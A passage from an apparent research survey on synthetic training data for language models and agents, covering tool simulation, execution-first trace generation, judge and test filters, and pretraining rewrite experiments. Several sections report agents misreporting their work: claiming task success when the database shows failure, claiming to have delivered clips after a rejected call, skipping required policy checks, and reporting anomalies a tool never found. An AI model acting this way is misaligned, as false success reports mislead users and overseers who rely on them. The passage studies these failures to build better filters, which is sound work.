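The single source was always a Llama model, like the student. The four-source data was therefore both more varied and less like the student's writing, and either difference could explain the result. A dataset written entirely by Qwen would help separate the two explanations. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of source diversity from the other effects of mixing models.

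Mixing sources had inconsistent effects on safety. Given jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals, the 8-billion-parameter student trained on one source produced 36.3% of all answers that were both harmful and well written. An equal split among the four versions would be 25%. But for a 70-billion-parameter student, training on several sources led to more such answers as the source models got larger. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that larger models may have different rules for refusing requests, which could give the student conflicting signals.

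### When simulated tools contradict themselves

Simulated tools can also give inconsistent replies, because each reply comes from a new model call. A tool simulator might return that Maria's kettle arrived 34 days ago and, two turns later, that her order does not exist. If one assistant handles payments and another handles disputes, their tools may give conflicting answers about whether she has already received a refund. A student model trained on such conversations learns to carry on despite contradictions.

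StateGen, the pipeline by Khedar and colleagues, addresses this with the shared record described earlier. The record starts as *S₀*, the facts in the scenario. When the assistant makes tool call *aₜ*, two model calls follow:

- the simulator writes a reply *rₜ* based on *aₜ* and the current record *Sₜ₋₁*
- a state manager produces the new record *Sₜ* from *Sₜ₋₁*, *aₜ* and *rₜ*

A fact may enter the record only if the scenario included it or a tool with permission to make changes created it. Looking up an order can't add a fact, but issuing a refund can change the account balance. All assistants share the same record, so the payments assistant and the disputes assistant should see the same refund.

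This improves consistency more than correctness. If the simulator refunds €400 for a €40 kettle and the state manager accepts it, later replies will all be consistent with the mistake. The state manager also adds a model call to every tool call. The judge's scores for not inventing tool calls or results were lower in another domain, at 8.62 out of 10 for customer-management conversations and 7.93 for a separate set of test scenarios.

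A simulator can also change the format of its replies, for instance by returning a delivery date as text in one turn and as a list in the next. *Beyond Quantity* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by saving the format of a tool's first reply and requiring it in all later ones. This doesn't stop the facts from changing, so it would complement a shared record.

Chen and colleagues also tested other parts of their pipeline, using 500 training examples for each version. The full version averaged 38.8 across six benchmark scores. The average fell to 36.8 when tools were chosen without regard to the variety of services, to 37.3 without a memory that steers generation toward rare situations, and to 37.5 without a tool for running code. Removing all three features lowered it to 32.2, and more than half of that drop came from Tau2-bench, where the student did worse than the untrained model.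 The versions were matched on number of examples but not on computation, and Chen and colleagues note that their method is slower and more expensive per example than simple sampling.

### Running the tools before writing the question

Pipelines that run real tools don't have to invent the tools' replies, but many attempts still fail. In Toucan, for example, an LLM writes a request and an agent then tries to fulfill it with real tools, but the request may need information that those tools can't provide.

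*Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. An LLM first outlines a sequence of operations, such as finding a company, retrieving its accounts and calculating its growth. A search program then fills in specific tools whose inputs and outputs match. The pipeline runs the sequence and discards it if any call fails. If every call succeeds, an LLM writes questions that the sequence would answer.

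The table compares this method with Toucan's. The last two rows are calculated on the assumption that the published costs and times include rejected attempts.

| | Execution first | Toucan |
|---|---|---|
| Valid traces | 80.8% | 15% |
| Cost per accepted trace | $0.05 | $0.12 |
| Time per accepted trace | 30 seconds | 114 seconds |
| NovelSum, a measure of how varied the requests are | 0.50 | 0.39 |
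| Cost per attempt | $0.04 | $0.02 |
| Time per attempt | 24 seconds | 17 seconds |

Computation was not held equal, since cost is one of the outcomes. The saving comes mainly from the higher yield, which plausibly results from checking the tools before writing the question. Other differences may also have helped. Some of the execution-first pipeline's tools return saved responses, which are faster and more reliable than live services. Eight different models wrote the outlines and questions, which may have increased variety.

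Every question comes from a sequence that worked, so the data will probably contain few requests the tools can't fulfill and few examples of an agent recovering from a failed call. Maria's refusal could still appear, because looking up the delivery date succeeds even though the refund does not.

Ouajdi and colleagues trained a student model on each dataset, but they warn against comparing the two students directly because they tested each one on its own benchmark. Compared with the untrained model, the execution-first student's scores rose by 0.086 for choosing the right tools and 0.195 for completing answers. The Toucan student's scores rose by 0.061 and 0.230.

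### Cost per accepted example

A Toucan attempt is cheaper and faster than an execution-first attempt, but per accepted trace, Toucan costs more than twice as much and takes nearly four times as long. Tokens per second doesn't capture this difference because it includes tokens from rejected examples. It can also make a pipeline look more productive just because its agents write longer conversations.

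If preparing the seeds costs *F*, each attempt costs *c*, the yield is *y* and the pipeline delivers *N* accepted examples, then

cost per accepted example = *F/N* + *c/y*

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, so a detailed taxonomy can be worthwhile for a large dataset. The second term grows quickly when the yield is low. If Simula discarded every law question its critics rejected, it would need about 2.6 attempts for each question it kept, compared with 1.02 for the cybersecurity questions with the lowest rejection rate.

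By the same accounting, a fairer test of extra agents would be to give the pipeline and a single well-prompted model the same budget, then train identical students on the data each produces. The developer could use the single model's budget to generate more examples and keep the best. Kim and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all report useful ablations, but none of them includes this comparison.

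A lenient filter makes any pipeline look cheap per accepted example, and Toucan and the execution-first pipeline apply different tests. The execution-first pipeline checks each trace before writing a question, so a trace can't fail for answering the wrong one. It also writes three questions for each accepted trace, which lowers the cost per question but repeats the same tool calls.

Cost per accepted example can be misleading when examples repeat, even if every example is correct. If the skewed task writer described earlier went from 1,000 to 10,000 requests at 5 cents per accepted example, that cost would stay the same, but the cost per distinct scenario would rise from $0.48 to $2.44.

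## Studies of filtering: how well judges, tests and replay remove bad data

The cost of an accepted example means little unless the filter accepts the right ones, and the yield alone can't show whether it does.

### Four checks and what each one misses

Agent pipelines mainly use four kinds of check. From roughly weakest to strongest, they are format validation, an LLM judge, generated unit tests, and replaying the tool calls against a database.

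Format validation uses a program to check that each call names an existing tool and supplies the required arguments. It is fast and always gives the same verdict on the same call. In *UniToolCall*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined ten public tool-use datasets and used checks of this kind, along with rules about language and permitted tools, to cut 1.52 million conversations to 387,000. But a call can pass format validation and still be wrong, such as one that refunds €400 for a €40 kettle.

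An LLM judge can detect a wrong amount, but it can also accept an agent's false claims. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five judges on Tau2-bench conversations, some of which ended with the agent claiming success when the database showed failure. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge would pick out the false one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing phrases raised the judges' scores whether or not the task was complete. Advani also reports 54% on a second benchmark, AppWorld, but that test included only failed runs. A perfect judge would rate them all as incomplete and score about 50%, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy.

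Unit tests run generated code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, so persuasive wording doesn't affect the outcome. But the tests miss errors on inputs they don't cover. Code for the shop's 30-day rule could pass tests for days 10 and 40 but wrongly refuse a refund on day 30. If a model wrote the tests, the expected results may also be wrong.

Replay, which Tau2-bench uses to calculate its reward, compares the final state of the database with the expected one. It would catch the €400 refund, but it doesn't check the conversation. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips without permission and the tool rejected the call. In one run the agent admitted the failure, and in the other it claimed to have delivered the clips. In both runs the agent later delivered the clips properly and earned full reward.

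Maria's case is harder still, because the correct outcome leaves her account unchanged. An assistant that promised her a refund and never issued it would pass. Replay can also miss skipped steps. Advani cites a finding by Cao and colleagues that 27% to 78% of the successes on a similar benchmark broke procedure, such as by bypassing a required policy check.

Programmed checks can be too strict as well. *EnvFactory* (2026) points out that correct runs may make the same lookups in a different order or use different but equally valid settings. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%). Some programmed checks failed agents that had reached a valid outcome by another route. LLM judges were less consistent. In 23 repetitions of one judge-scored benchmark with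 the same model, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%.

Combining checks covers more of these gaps. The pipeline in *Davinci-Tool* (2026) replays the calls, validates the format, and then uses one judge for consistency and another for coherence and quality. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark in which an LLM judge assesses matters such as communication but can't override a failed database check. Its verdicts matched experts' 95.5% of the time. None of these checks looks for hidden traits or for benchmark questions, which require separate decontamination filters.

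### The arithmetic of a filter

Let *g* be the share of rows that are good before filtering, *a* the share of good rows that the filter accepts, and *b* the share of bad rows that it accepts. Then

bad share of the kept data = (1 − *g*)*b* / [*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*]

The table shows the results for a filter that accepts 95% of good rows and 10% of bad ones.

| Pipeline | Rows started | Good rows kept | Bad rows kept | Bad share |
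|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the rows are good | 1,000,000 | 475,000 | 50,000 | 9.5% |
| Same generator, twice the throughput | 2,000,000 | 950,000 | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| Cheaper generator, 20% good | 1,000,000 | 190,000 | 80,000 | 29.6% |
| Cheaper generator, twice the throughput | 2,000,000 | 380,000 | 160,000 | 29.6% |

Higher throughput increases the number of bad rows but not their share. A weaker generator increases their share, even though the filter is just as accurate. Even at twice the better generator's throughput, the weaker one delivers fewer good rows and more than three times as many bad ones.

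The filter multiplies the ratio of bad to good rows by *b*/*a*. The cheaper generator produces four bad rows for every good one, while the better generator produces one, so the cheaper generator's filter would have to accept no more than 2.5% of bad rows to match the better generator's data. *a* and *b* may also change with the generator, because a weaker model may make mistakes that are easier to spot.

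A developer who has measured *a* and *b* on a sample can use the yield *y* to estimate the generator's share of good rows, *g* = (*y* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). In the example, a drop in yield from 52.5% to 27% would mean that this share had fallen from 50% to 20%. Without *a* and *b*, the yield is hard to interpret, as with Matrix's web pipeline, which kept about 5% of its pages.

### How judges compare with human reviewers

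*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to calculate both rates for a real judge. Its dataset, Trajel, contains 225 trajectories of agents working on industrial maintenance tasks. An LLM judge and a human reviewer separately looked for hallucinations, defined as claims or actions that the evidence, the task or the agent's role didn't support. In one trajectory, an anomaly detection tool returned nothing, but the agent reported finding anomalies in a chiller.

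Humans found hallucinations in 68.3% of the 224 trajectories with complete labels.

| | Human: no hallucination | Human: hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: no hallucination | 35 | 12 |
| Judge: hallucination | 36 | 141 |

A pipeline that kept only the trajectories the judge passed would have 47 left, 12 of them bad. The bad share would fall from 68% to 26%, but 36 of the 71 good trajectories would be lost. The judge accepted 49% of good trajectories and 8% of bad ones. At those rates, if half the trajectories had been good before filtering, about 14% of the kept data would be bad.

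The judge and the humans agreed on 78.6% of the trajectories. Both flagged most of them, however, so they would have agreed on 60.6% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (0.7857 − 0.6062) / (1 − 0.6062) = 0.456

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The judge passed 4 of the 17 trajectories in which the agent referred to something that had never happened, compared with 4 of the 95 with procedural errors such as skipped steps. These numbers are small, but false references may be harder to catch because detecting them requires checking the whole history.

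*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) compared two judge models, GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol, to see whether the choice of judge mattered. They agreed on 91 of 100 trajectories. This comparison did not use human labels, so it doesn't show how accurate either model was. If each trajectory has one correct verdict, the models made at least nine errors between them on the trajectories where they disagreed. The 91 agreements could all be correct, or they could include many cases in which both models accepted the same false claim.

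The filter still improved the training data. It kept 2,871 of 4,413 trajectories, and a student trained on them completed 56.6% of its test tasks, compared with 49.2% for a student trained on data that had not gone through this check. The comparison does not show how many bad trajectories remained.

Raising the cutoff for a judge's scores doesn't necessarily remove all the bad data. *DKL* (2026) used a Llama judge to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those that scored 10. This filter removed between a quarter and a third of the data from two books, but only about 71% of the pairs that humans had identified as badly formed.

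Human labels contain errors too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 trajectories that earlier annotators had marked successful and found that 8 had failed. Some of the disagreements in Trajel may therefore be the reviewers' mistakes.

Checking a sample by hand is practical, but the resulting estimates are rough. The reviews by Vaghasiya and colleagues took 10.8 minutes of expert time per task. If a filter accepts 20 of 200 rows known to be bad, its true acceptance rate for bad rows could plausibly be from 7% to 15%. For the cheaper generator in the example, the bad share of the kept data could then be from 22% to 39%.

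### Why ten judges count as three or four

Many pipelines try to make judging more reliable by asking several models and keeping the rows on which most agree. This works best if the judges make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges (five open-weight models with two prompts each). The judges chose the better of two responses on 1,133 examples with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206, where 0 means that one judge's mistakes provide no information about the other's.

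Suppose *n* judges have equally variable errors, and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is then 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent judges. They therefore provide as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent judges. For ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, this is 10/2.854, or about 3.5. More judges of the same kind would add little, because the formula can never exceed 1/*r*. Even a thousand would count as fewer than five.

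Stronger judges made fewer errors, but their errors were more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on a subset of the examples, with an average error correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, three judges count as 1.4 independent ones. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier models' errors and open-weight models' errors was only 0.07.

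A larger effective number of judges doesn't always mean better decisions. Eleven frontier and open-weight judges counted as 3.8 independent ones, but their majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok. Hossain and colleagues warn against using the effective number to predict a vote's accuracy.

When a row has to pass every judge, correlated errors let more bad rows through. If two judges each accept 10% of bad rows and their errors are independent, 1% of bad rows will pass both. If their errors on bad rows have a correlation of 0.56, about 6% will pass both (0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9). In that case, the second judge removes less than half of the bad rows that the first one accepted.

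### The verification ceiling

Adding tests raises a different problem, which Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) call the verification ceiling in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. When models write both the solutions and the tests, the tests limit the quality and variety of the training data. If a model gets a difficult problem wrong when writing its tests, filtering discards correct solutions to that problem.

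One study trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 synthetic programming examples per experiment, varying how the examples were selected and keeping the other training data the same. Requiring solutions to pass two generated tests instead of one raised the share of benchmark problems the model solved on its first attempt by 3 percentage points. Requiring three or four tests lowered that share again, and the stricter filters removed a disproportionate number of difficult problems.

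Faulty tests can produce this pattern. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of rejecting a correct solution to an easy problem and a 30% chance for a hard one. If the faults are independent, a correct solution passes all four tests 66% of the time for an easy problem and 24% for a hard one. If passing three of the four tests is enough, these figures rise to 95% and 65%.

In the experiments, student models generally did best when solutions had to pass 60% to 80% of their tests rather than all of them, but the benefit depended on the tests. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% raised the score by one point with tests aimed at unusual cases but lowered it by half a point with basic tests, which let too many bad solutions through.

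A review by human programmers suggests that the strict filter discards many working solutions. The researchers compared the verdicts of the basic generated tests on 300 Python solutions with those of tests written by experts. Only 21% of the generated test sets were both correct and complete, and agreement with the experts' tests was close to chance (a kappa of 0.07). Of the solutions that failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers.

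Correctness still matters. Gureja and colleagues also trained one student on solutions that passed the generated tests and another on solutions to the same 41,000 problems that failed them. The student trained on passing solutions did 3 points better. Looser filters seem to help because they recover good solutions and hard problems, not because wrong answers are useful.

Filtering with LLM judges produced training data about as good as filtering with tests aimed at unusual cases. A judge that never runs the code can therefore be as useful as an imperfect set of tests, which makes it harder to rank the checks. The solutions chosen by the judges and the tests overlapped by only about a third.

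Filtering may matter more for difficult tasks. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares students trained on all of a teacher's attempts at command-line tasks with students trained only on those that passed a check. For easier tasks, filtering removed 28% of the data and barely changed the score (56.0 without filtering, 56.4 with it). For harder tasks, it removed half the data and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. The reported uncertainty was 2 to 3 points for each score, so both differences could be due to chance.

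### Checking against the source and retrying failures

A judge can check a row more easily if it has the source material the row was generated from. For Maria's conversation, the source is the shop's returns policy. If the assistant tells her that she has 30 days from purchase, a judge with the policy can see that the period starts at delivery. A pipeline can supply the source material if it records where each row came from. Researchers call this kind of check a provenance-based gate.

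*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) used this approach for questions about German law. A reviewer model received only the statute behind each question and could discard questions but not change them. It removed about a quarter, leaving 23,905 of 31,777.

In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of giving a judge the source, using 3,507 dialogue examples with known labels. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and equals 1 for a perfect filter. Their largest judge scored 0.614 with the exact source and 0.590 with a source found by searching afterward. The smallest judge did slightly better with the searched source than with the exact one. A judge that rated general quality without any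 source scored only 0.184 and rejected most of the faithful answers.

Even with the exact source, the filter made many mistakes and did only slightly better than with a source found by searching. Still, recording the source takes few resources. A source check doesn't test whether the source is right or whether the answer is helpful. In the study's own generated data, the source check and the quality check rejected largely different rows, which supports using both.

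The same study compared two ways of rescuing rejected rows. One generated a new answer, up to five times. The other diagnosed the failure first, then changed the settings or rewrote the answer. With the largest generator, 88.5% of rows eventually passed with diagnosis and 72.2% with plain retries. Diagnosis also appeared to catch 89.3% of the errors that the researchers had planted in about a fifth of the rows, compared with 48.7% for plain retries.

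The second comparison appears to measure the two methods at different stages. With diagnosis, the filter caught 89.3% of the planted errors and rejected 29.3% of the other rows. Together, these rejections make up about 41% of all rows, but only 11.5% failed in the end, so the figures must count rejections before repair. For plain retries, the corresponding rejections make up 27% of all rows, which matches the final failures. The results therefore support the higher yield from diagnosis but not the claim that it catches nearly twice as many errors.

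A high yield after retries can be misleading, because every new attempt gives a bad answer another chance to pass the filter. Suppose only 5% of a generator's answers to a hard task are good, and the filter again accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. A single attempt passes 14% of the time. Within five attempts, 54% of such tasks have an accepted answer, but two-thirds of those answers are bad.

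*CasualSynth* (2026) offers a way to monitor this risk. Its pipeline revises each example up to ten times using feedback from a checking model. Easy examples passed early, while hard ones used all ten revisions. The paper measures the share of accepted examples in which a human found an error that the checker had missed. Breaking this share down by number of revisions would show whether examples accepted after more revisions are less reliable.

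Retries also slow a pipeline down. The diagnosis method of Bhattacharjee and colleagues can need six model calls in sequence for one row, so repaired rows are more likely to exceed time limits.

### How filters make data less diverse

A filter can make a dataset less diverse even if every row it keeps is correct. Suppose half the good answers are long and half are short, and a judge accepts 95% of the long ones and 60% of the short ones. Long answers will make up 61% of the good answers it keeps. If a second judge with the same acceptance rates independently filters those answers, the long ones will make up 71%.

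LLM judges differ in the kinds of answer they favor. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that response length influenced three of four judges, and that the judges varied in how much they valued content that appeared in only one response. Two judges can match human choices equally often and still favor different kinds of answer, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a judge. In the experiments by Gureja and colleagues, the selections two LLM judges made from the same solutions had an overlap of only 49%.

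A model that grades its own output may reinforce its existing tendencies. Liang and colleagues used one Qwen model both to generate their synthetic tool-use examples and to score them. They dropped a tool from the synthetic data if it had no acceptable example after three retries. This removes the tools the model uses least successfully, which may be the ones for which a student model would benefit most from examples. A close relationship between generator and judge can also distort later evaluations, a problem known as preference leakage.

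Simple filtering rules can remove whole topics from a dataset. Liang and colleagues excluded tools whose descriptions mentioned dates or times, because benchmarks handle expressions such as "tomorrow" differently. This rule would exclude a tool that looks up a delivery date, along with every conversation that used it. One of their source datasets shrank from 995 conversations to 7 after filtering.

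Comparing the data before and after filtering can reveal such losses, but a category may also shrink because the generator made more mistakes in it. To separate the two causes, a developer can have people review some rejected rows from each category. If the filter rejects many more good rows in one category than in another, generating more data will reproduce the imbalance. That category needs a different threshold or check.

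## Training experiments: what students learn from cheap and fast data

Filters and prompts matter only if they change what a student model learns. Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Hugging Face, generated more than a trillion tokens and ran dozens of training experiments to find a recipe for FinePhrase.

### The FinePhrase experiments

Each experiment started with web pages, usually from the public FineWeb collection. A generator rewrote the pages in a set format, such as a mathematics problem with a worked solution. The researchers combined about 10.5 billion tokens of this text with the same amount of original web text and trained a new student with 1.2 billion parameters on the mixture. They averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks in six categories, including reading comprehension and mathematics. Between experiments, they changed the prompt, the generator or the source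 pages.

The scores are useful only for comparing one student with another, because they are not plain percentages of correct answers. On PIQA, for instance, a model chooses between two options, so guessing would give 50%, but the students score about 6.

The generator in the table is the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The rewritten text and the original web text both come from FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as highly educational.

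| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Educational FineWeb pages only | 11.82 |
| DCLM, another web collection, only | 13.77 |
| FineWeb pages and summaries | 13.01 |
| FineWeb pages and Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| FineWeb pages and tutorials | 14.30 |
| FineWeb pages and lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| FineWeb pages and tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| FineWeb pages and mathematics problems | 15.31 |

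Niklaus and colleagues use DCLM as their baseline because it was the best existing dataset they tested. Summaries and paraphrases did not improve on that baseline. But the generator was rewriting FineWeb pages, which scored only 11.82 on their own, and even plain paraphrases scored 1.3 points higher than the original pages.

When the researchers repeated two of the conditions with different random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.49. The order of neighboring rows in the table could therefore easily change with different seeds, but the gap between the mathematics problems and the original pages is far too large to be due to chance.

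Rewriting also made poor pages useful for training. A student model trained only on FineWeb's least educational pages scored 8.83. One trained on tutorials rewritten from those pages, mixed with educational pages, scored 12.99, higher than one trained on the educational pages alone.

### Mixing in web text

Students trained only on rewritten text did worse than those also trained on original web text. Without web text, the score for tutorials fell from 14.30 to 12.32 and the score for tables from 14.83 to 13.74. The score for mathematics problems barely changed (15.31 and 15.20). Web text helped most consistently with everyday language and common sense. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, the student trained on tables scored 6.05 without web text and 7.38 with it. A student trained on DCLM alone scored 9.25, so adding web text recovered only part of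 the loss from rewriting.

The exact proportion of synthetic text mattered less. With a better generator, the average over four formats rose from 15.1 at 10% synthetic to 16.4 at 50%, and stayed between 16.7 and 16.8 from 60% to 90%.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) recommends a lower synthetic share, about 30%. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text reached the same validation loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone, while rewritten text alone was no faster. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark scores instead, and many of their benchmarks consist of questions like the ones in their synthetic data, which may explain why their best share is higher. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes a 20-trillion-token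 dataset for Arcee AI's Trinity models, half of it synthetic.

### Generator size and cost

Average scores stopped improving once the generator had about 1 billion parameters. The table shows results for Gemma 3 generators with the mathematics prompt. The last two columns give individual benchmark scores for the 1.2-billion-parameter student.

| Generator parameters | Average, 1.2B student | Average, 6.2B student | GSM8K | SQuAD v2 |
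|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 14.39 | 10.60 | 44.42 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 16.85 | 12.36 | 53.81 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 16.69 | 13.51 | 46.03 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 17.06 | 13.96 | 43.39 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 16.69 | 14.30 | 42.08 |

Students' scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, rose with every increase in generator size. Their scores on SQuAD v2, which tests reading comprehension, fell by almost 12 points between the 1-billion and 27-billion generators. SQuAD v2 makes up a twelfth of the average, so this fall alone lowered the largest generator's average by about 0.98 points. That average was only 0.55 points below the 1-billion generator's, which means the largest generator did slightly better on the other 11 benchmarks taken together. A developer who mainly wants a student to be good at mathematics may still have a reason to use a larger generator.

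A more demanding prompt also raised the minimum generator size needed for the best student scores. With the REWIRE project's prompt, the generator plays an expert who plans the rewrite before writing it. Students scored 13.73 when the generator had 1 billion parameters and 14.58 when it had 4 billion, and larger generators did not improve the score further.

The experiments differed much more in compute than in score. Generating the data took 8 GPU-days in the least demanding experiments, but more than 15 GPU-months for the planning prompt with the 27-billion-parameter model. For the final dataset, Niklaus and colleagues chose the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 and the four structured formats. The model generated all 486 billion tokens (1.35 billion examples) in about 14,700 GPU-hours, or six days on 100 GPUs. A student trained on the table portion mixed with educational web pages scored 17.18,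 against 13.77 for DCLM. In this setting, then, data from a small, fast model did not produce worse students.

### Template collapse

The choice between two generators of the same size mattered more than increasing generator size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. SmolLM2 and one of the Qwen 3 models both have 1.7 billion parameters. Qwen 3 followed the mathematics prompt far more reliably, but the student trained on its data performed worse. The first row of the table comes from a sample of 1,000 outputs, and the next four come from samples of 10,000.

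| | SmolLM2 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a complete problem and solution | 68% | 100% |
| Outputs without any digits | 23.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct equations | 57.3% | 78.9% |
| Different openings (first ten characters) | 1,897 | 40 |
| Outputs with the most common opening | 3,235 | 7,619 |
| Average student score over four formats | 16.55 | 14.49 |

Niklaus and colleagues attribute the result to template collapse, meaning that outputs on different topics share the same structure. About three-quarters of Qwen 3's outputs began with the label "Problem:". Once a student can predict the template, it learns almost nothing from those tokens. SmolLM2's outputs also varied more in length, from 4 to 4,000 tokens, compared with 100 to 2,600 for Qwen 3.

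This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Ten characters contain little more than the label, and two datasets can start every example with "Problem:" and still differ greatly in what follows. Other generators don't fit the pattern well. Falcon 3 had only 476 different openings but trained the second-best student, while Gemma 3 had 1,857, almost as many as SmolLM2, but its student came fifth of six. Across the six families, the rank correlation between the number of openings and the student's score is 0.49, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

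SmolLM2 may also have done well because its developers had trained it on rewriting tasks. One benchmark, SQuAD v2, accounted for more than half of the 2.06-point gap between the two students.

The researchers also measured semantic variety with the Vendi score, and they report a correlation of −0.29 between consistent formatting and student performance. This correlation is unlikely to be a coincidence (p < 0.01), but consistency accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank (0.29² ≈ 0.08). The datasets also differed in other ways, so even this 8% may not be due to formatting. A more direct test would use a program to vary the headings and layout of Qwen 3's outputs, leave the problems unchanged, and train a new student.

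There is better evidence that diversity in a broader sense helps. *Prismatic Synthesis* covers more than 300 training runs that controlled for the amount and quality of data. The researchers measured diversity with G-Vendi, which is based on gradients, or how each example would change a model's parameters. G-Vendi strongly predicted performance on unfamiliar reasoning tests. Two examples that differ only in wording could have similar gradients, so just shuffling the headings might raise G-Vendi only slightly.

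A fixed format may affect ideas as well as wording. Fortier and colleagues trained a base model on metaphors of the form "time is a river" and, separately, on the rarer form "like a river, time is". The model's most frequent comparisons were similar in both cases, but it repeated them less with the rarer form.

### Formats that resemble the tests

Many of the benchmarks consist of questions with short answers, and so does much of the synthetic text. A student might therefore score higher because it was trained on the format, not because it learned more. The mathematics student led DCLM by 1.54 points, 0.94 of which came from SQuAD v2. All four structured formats scored below DCLM on PIQA and HellaSwag, which are closer to continuing ordinary text. Niklaus and colleagues warn that readers should separate general data quality from this kind of match with the benchmarks.

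Practice with the format probably doesn't explain everything. The tutorial prompt produces instructions rather than questions, yet students trained on tutorials scored 2.5 points higher than those trained only on the original pages.

Another experiment, in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), used real rather than generated conversational text. It increased the share of web pages such as question forums and customer support from 3.67% to 50%. Average accuracy across 14 benchmarks rose only from 43.2% to 44.1%. In the same paper, rewriting good pages raised accuracy by 3.6 points over a mixture of good and ordinary web pages. The two tests used somewhat different scoring, but the contrast suggests that style alone gives a modest gain.

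### Do varied strategies keep helping?

Maini and colleagues work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation, and their paper presents BeyondWeb, a method in the company's product that rewrites text in several formats and styles. They trained students with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. In the mixtures of synthetic data and web text, 40% of the tokens were synthetic. The student trained on the BeyondWeb mixture averaged 63.7% across 14 benchmarks. Nvidia's Nemotron data, which also uses varied prompts, gave 61.1%, and Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories, gave 58.6%. Web text alone gave 56.6%.

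As training continued, BeyondWeb's lead over web text kept growing, while the benefits of datasets with a single style leveled off. Maini and colleagues credit BeyondWeb's variety, but the datasets they compare also differ in other ways. BeyondWeb started from selected high-quality pages, whereas the single-format dataset of questions and answers started from ordinary ones. Cosmopedia contains only about 27 billion tokens, so the researchers had to repeat it about 15 times to supply 40% of their longest run, which used 1 trillion tokens. The leveling off could therefore come from repeated examples rather than a lack of stylistic variety.

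Niklaus and colleagues tested two prompts from the BeyondWeb paper, one for continuing a page and one for summarizing it, and neither matched DCLM. This is weak evidence about BeyondWeb itself, because Maini and colleagues used those prompts as simple comparisons. DatologyAI has not released the dataset, so outsiders can't test the full recipe.

The two groups agree more closely on generators. Maini and colleagues had four models rewrite the same kind of text. The models' own benchmark scores ranged from 59.6% to 66.6%, but their students all scored between 48.9% and 49.9%, and the model with the lowest score produced the best student. Four models are too few to show that weaker generators are better, but a strong benchmark score didn't guarantee better training data. Among Llama generators, students scored 47.3% with a 1-billion-parameter model, 48.8% with a 3-billion one and 49.2% with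 an 8-billion one, so the gains faded at about 3 billion parameters rather than 1 billion. Kang and colleagues put the threshold at about 8 billion, but none of the studies found that rewriting web pages requires a very large model.

Generating more data eventually helps less, too. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents SynthLLM, which extracts concepts from many documents and recombines them into new examples. For mathematics, gains gradually diminished near 300 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter student reached its best performance at 1 trillion tokens, and a 3-billion-parameter student needed 4 trillion. If the same limit applied to FinePhrase's pipeline, its 100 GPUs would generate 300 billion tokens in less than four days. Doubling the server's speed would halve that time but wouldn't change the number of tokens at which gains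 diminish.

### From rewritten pages to agent trajectories

FinePhrase rewrites each page in a single step. The generator takes its facts from the page and never has to handle unexpected tool results or choose actions that affect later steps. None of the training experiments in this section used agent trajectories or tested students on tool use, so applying their results to agents means extrapolating.

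The finding about small generators seems the least likely to carry over. SmolLM2's text produced the best student in the comparison even though 43% of its equations were wrong. Such errors can do less harm in pre-training text than in Maria's conversation, where a single mistake decides the outcome.

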